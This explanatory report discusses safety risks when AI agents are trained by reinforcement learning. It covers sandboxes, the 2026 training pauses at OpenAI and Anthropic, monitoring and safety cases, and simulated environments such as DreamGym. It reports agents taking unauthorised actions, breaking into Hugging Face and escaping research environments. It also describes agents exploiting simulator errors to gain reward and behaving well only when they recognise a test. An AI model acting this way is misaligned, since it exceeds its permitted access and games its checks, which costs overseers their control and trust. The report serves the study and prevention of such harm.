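Training is more likely to reduce harmful outputs when they interfere with the task. In one experiment where the instructions told Llama to leak data, the share of harmful outputs dropped quickly, then stayed low but above zero. Llama had mostly written harmful code in place of a solution, so it failed the tests and lost reward. A more capable model could add the harmful code to a working solution without losing reward, as in the example with the 60% success rate. When the researchers also rewarded Llama for following its instructions, the share of harmful outputs rose.

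Additional training on refusals clearly helped two Qwen models but had little effect on Llama.

A sandbox is the more obvious protection, but Zhang and colleagues found several open-source programs for this kind of training that had none. Some sandboxes allow network access by default, and even a strict one may not stop a model from filling the memory and crashing the training run. The researchers expect such harm to be sporadic under current practice, because it typically requires special background information or a carefully prepared environment. However, ROME's developers reported unauthorised actions without any such prompting.

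### What the pauses of 2026 changed

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Two leading companies slowed some of their training in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six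 weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

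Monitoring also takes time to stop an agent. Under the rules from August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A newer control stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, but it doesn't shorten the time people need to decide. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers.

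Developers could also be required to show that a training run is safe before they continue it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends this idea to training by calling for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues, with full safety cases as a long-term goal. Under the procedure, as summarised in Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee writes a dissenting report, every senior reviewer can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

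Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He expects that pressure to continue development will turn safety cases into a formality. He mainly criticizes safety cases used to justify releasing models.

It might be easier to argue that a training run is safe, because the argument can rest on what the agent can reach rather than what it would choose to do. But even the agent's reach is hard to establish. Before OpenAI resumed training, its test agents found ways out of the research environment, and the company had to close them.

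### A language model in place of the environment

An agent that can't use real systems needs something else to practise on. ROME's developers built an online shop with a real product catalogue, along with simulated file systems and billing systems. Language models played some of the users. A program tracked every change, so it could check at the end whether the agent had bought the right product. However, each system needs its own program, and copying a complicated website this way is a lot of work.

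A language model can do the job of that program. It reads the agent's action and writes what the tool or website would have returned, much as in the ToolEmu scenarios with the smart lock. If the agent issues a command to delete a folder, the model writes that the folder is gone, but no real machine runs the command. If everything had been simulated this way, ROME's unauthorised actions would have had no effect outside the simulation.

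Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, used this idea in DreamGym, a system for training agents by reinforcement learning. At its centre is an "experience model" M, which predicts the result of each action:

(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁) = M(task, history up to step t, similar past steps)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the next situation, described in words, and rₜ₊₁ is the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. M first writes out its reasoning about what the action would cause. For example, if an agent in an online shop puts a shirt in the basket without choosing a size, M might write that the shop needs a size and then return a page with an error message. The similar past steps come from a store of recorded episodes and make M less likely to generate false facts.

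To train M, the researchers took episodes from public datasets and had a language model explain why each action led to the next situation. M then learned to reproduce both the explanation and the result by minimising

L = − log P(explanation | action, context) − log P(next situation | explanation, action, context)

The context includes the current situation, the history and similar past steps. M describes a web page as a short list of its elements and leaves out most of the underlying code, so it needs relatively little training data.

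M also generates new tasks by varying existing ones that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Tasks with mixed results are the most useful for training, because if all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the average, R − b is zero, and the agent learns nothing.

On WebArena, a set of mock websites for testing agents, DreamGym did more than 30% better than every method the researchers compared it with. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but expensive, agents trained only in DreamGym matched agents trained in the original environment. Agents trained first in DreamGym and then in the original environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the original, while using less than 10% as much data from it.

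If that saving carried over to the earlier training run of 512,000 episodes, the agent would need at most 51,200 real ones. M also scores the simulated episodes, so people don't have to judge them. Total computing could still rise, because M must generate a response to every simulated action. *Let It Flow* cites estimates that producing episodes already accounts for about 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning.

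### What an agent can learn from a faulty simulator

Small simulator errors add up over long episodes. If each simulated response has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 36% of 50-step episodes contain no error. Random errors mostly slow learning, but an error that the agent can repeat is worse because training rewards the agent for exploiting it. For example, a simulated shop might sometimes count an order as complete when the agent merely says it is.

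| Strategy | Success in the simulator | Success in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the product, pay and confirm | 60% | 60% |
| Announce that the order is complete | 70% | 0% |

Training would move the agent towards the announcement. Its measured success would rise from 60% to 70% while its real success fell to zero. This is over-optimisation, with the simulator as the proxy reward. DreamGym also adds new simulated episodes to its store of examples, so a mistake could guide later responses. Real recordings in the same store should correct some mistakes, but only if they cover a similar situation.

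Chen and colleagues argue that training doesn't require a perfectly realistic environment, as long as the experience is varied, informative and shows what the agent's actions cause. Their results support this for completing tasks, but an agent may need details to avoid harm that it doesn't need to complete the task. For example, a shortened page description might leave out a notice that deleting a file removes it for everyone. The agent could then delete the file, finish its task and get a reward of 1.

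A developer could have the simulator report a cost for each harmful action, as constrained training requires. But the simulator can do this only for harms it represents. ROME's unauthorised actions affected the training servers, which a simulated shop or file system would not normally include.

Simulated users can also teach an agent the wrong lessons. For example, if Kongsilp's simulated users had always complained clearly, the experiment would have missed the damage that polite reactions can do. Real users may also change their minds, leave without explaining why, or not know what they want.

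An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation, as Cursor's Composer sometimes did. If training punishes harm only in simulated environments, an agent that can tell them apart from real ones can avoid punishment by behaving well only in simulation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models realise they are in a test and to set thresholds above which work has to stop. Tracking this is harder if the model doesn't mention the test in its reasoning.

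These problems limit what simulated results can show in a safety case. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers normally limit their claim that a system is safe to stated operating conditions. A million harmless episodes in a simulated office are good evidence that an agent is safe in that office, but much weaker evidence that it is safe in a real one where people share files and some emails contain traps.

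### A short supervised stage after simulation

A small amount of real use can reveal a simulator's largest errors. In the shop example, 100 real episodes would measure the agent's success rate to within about 10 percentage points, more than enough to notice a fall from 60% to zero. They would reveal much less about rare harm. By the rule of three, if none of the 100 episodes caused harm, the harm rate could still be 3%.

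Simulation also makes it more practical to supervise every real episode. If the agent needs 51,200 real episodes, reviewing them all takes about 8,500 hours, the same as reviewing 10% of the original run. To prevent harm, a person would have to approve each action before it takes effect. At 50 actions per episode and 30 seconds per action, this would take about 21,000 hours. A developer would therefore need to shorten the real stage further or have an automatic filter, like the Blocker from the Atari experiments, make most of the decisions.

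Training that filter takes much less watching in a simulator, because developers can plant hazards there, as ROME's developers did in their tasks. If the simulator presents enough hazards to make 1 action in 100 catastrophic instead of 1 in 10,000, the earlier estimate of 1,400 hours of watching falls to about 14. Nobody gets hurt when the agent makes these mistakes, and developers can test each new version of the agent on the same hazard.

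Cursor argues that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, which is a good reason to keep a stage of training with real users. But the agent can make its clumsiest mistakes in simulation first, and its first real tasks can involve copies of files, small spending limits and messages that a person reads before they go out. The main risk is that the agent leaves simulation more skilled but with a harmful habit that the simulator never exposed. The filter would also miss that habit if it had learned only from planted hazards, so people would still need to watch the first real episodes and add any new kinds of harm to the filter's training examples.
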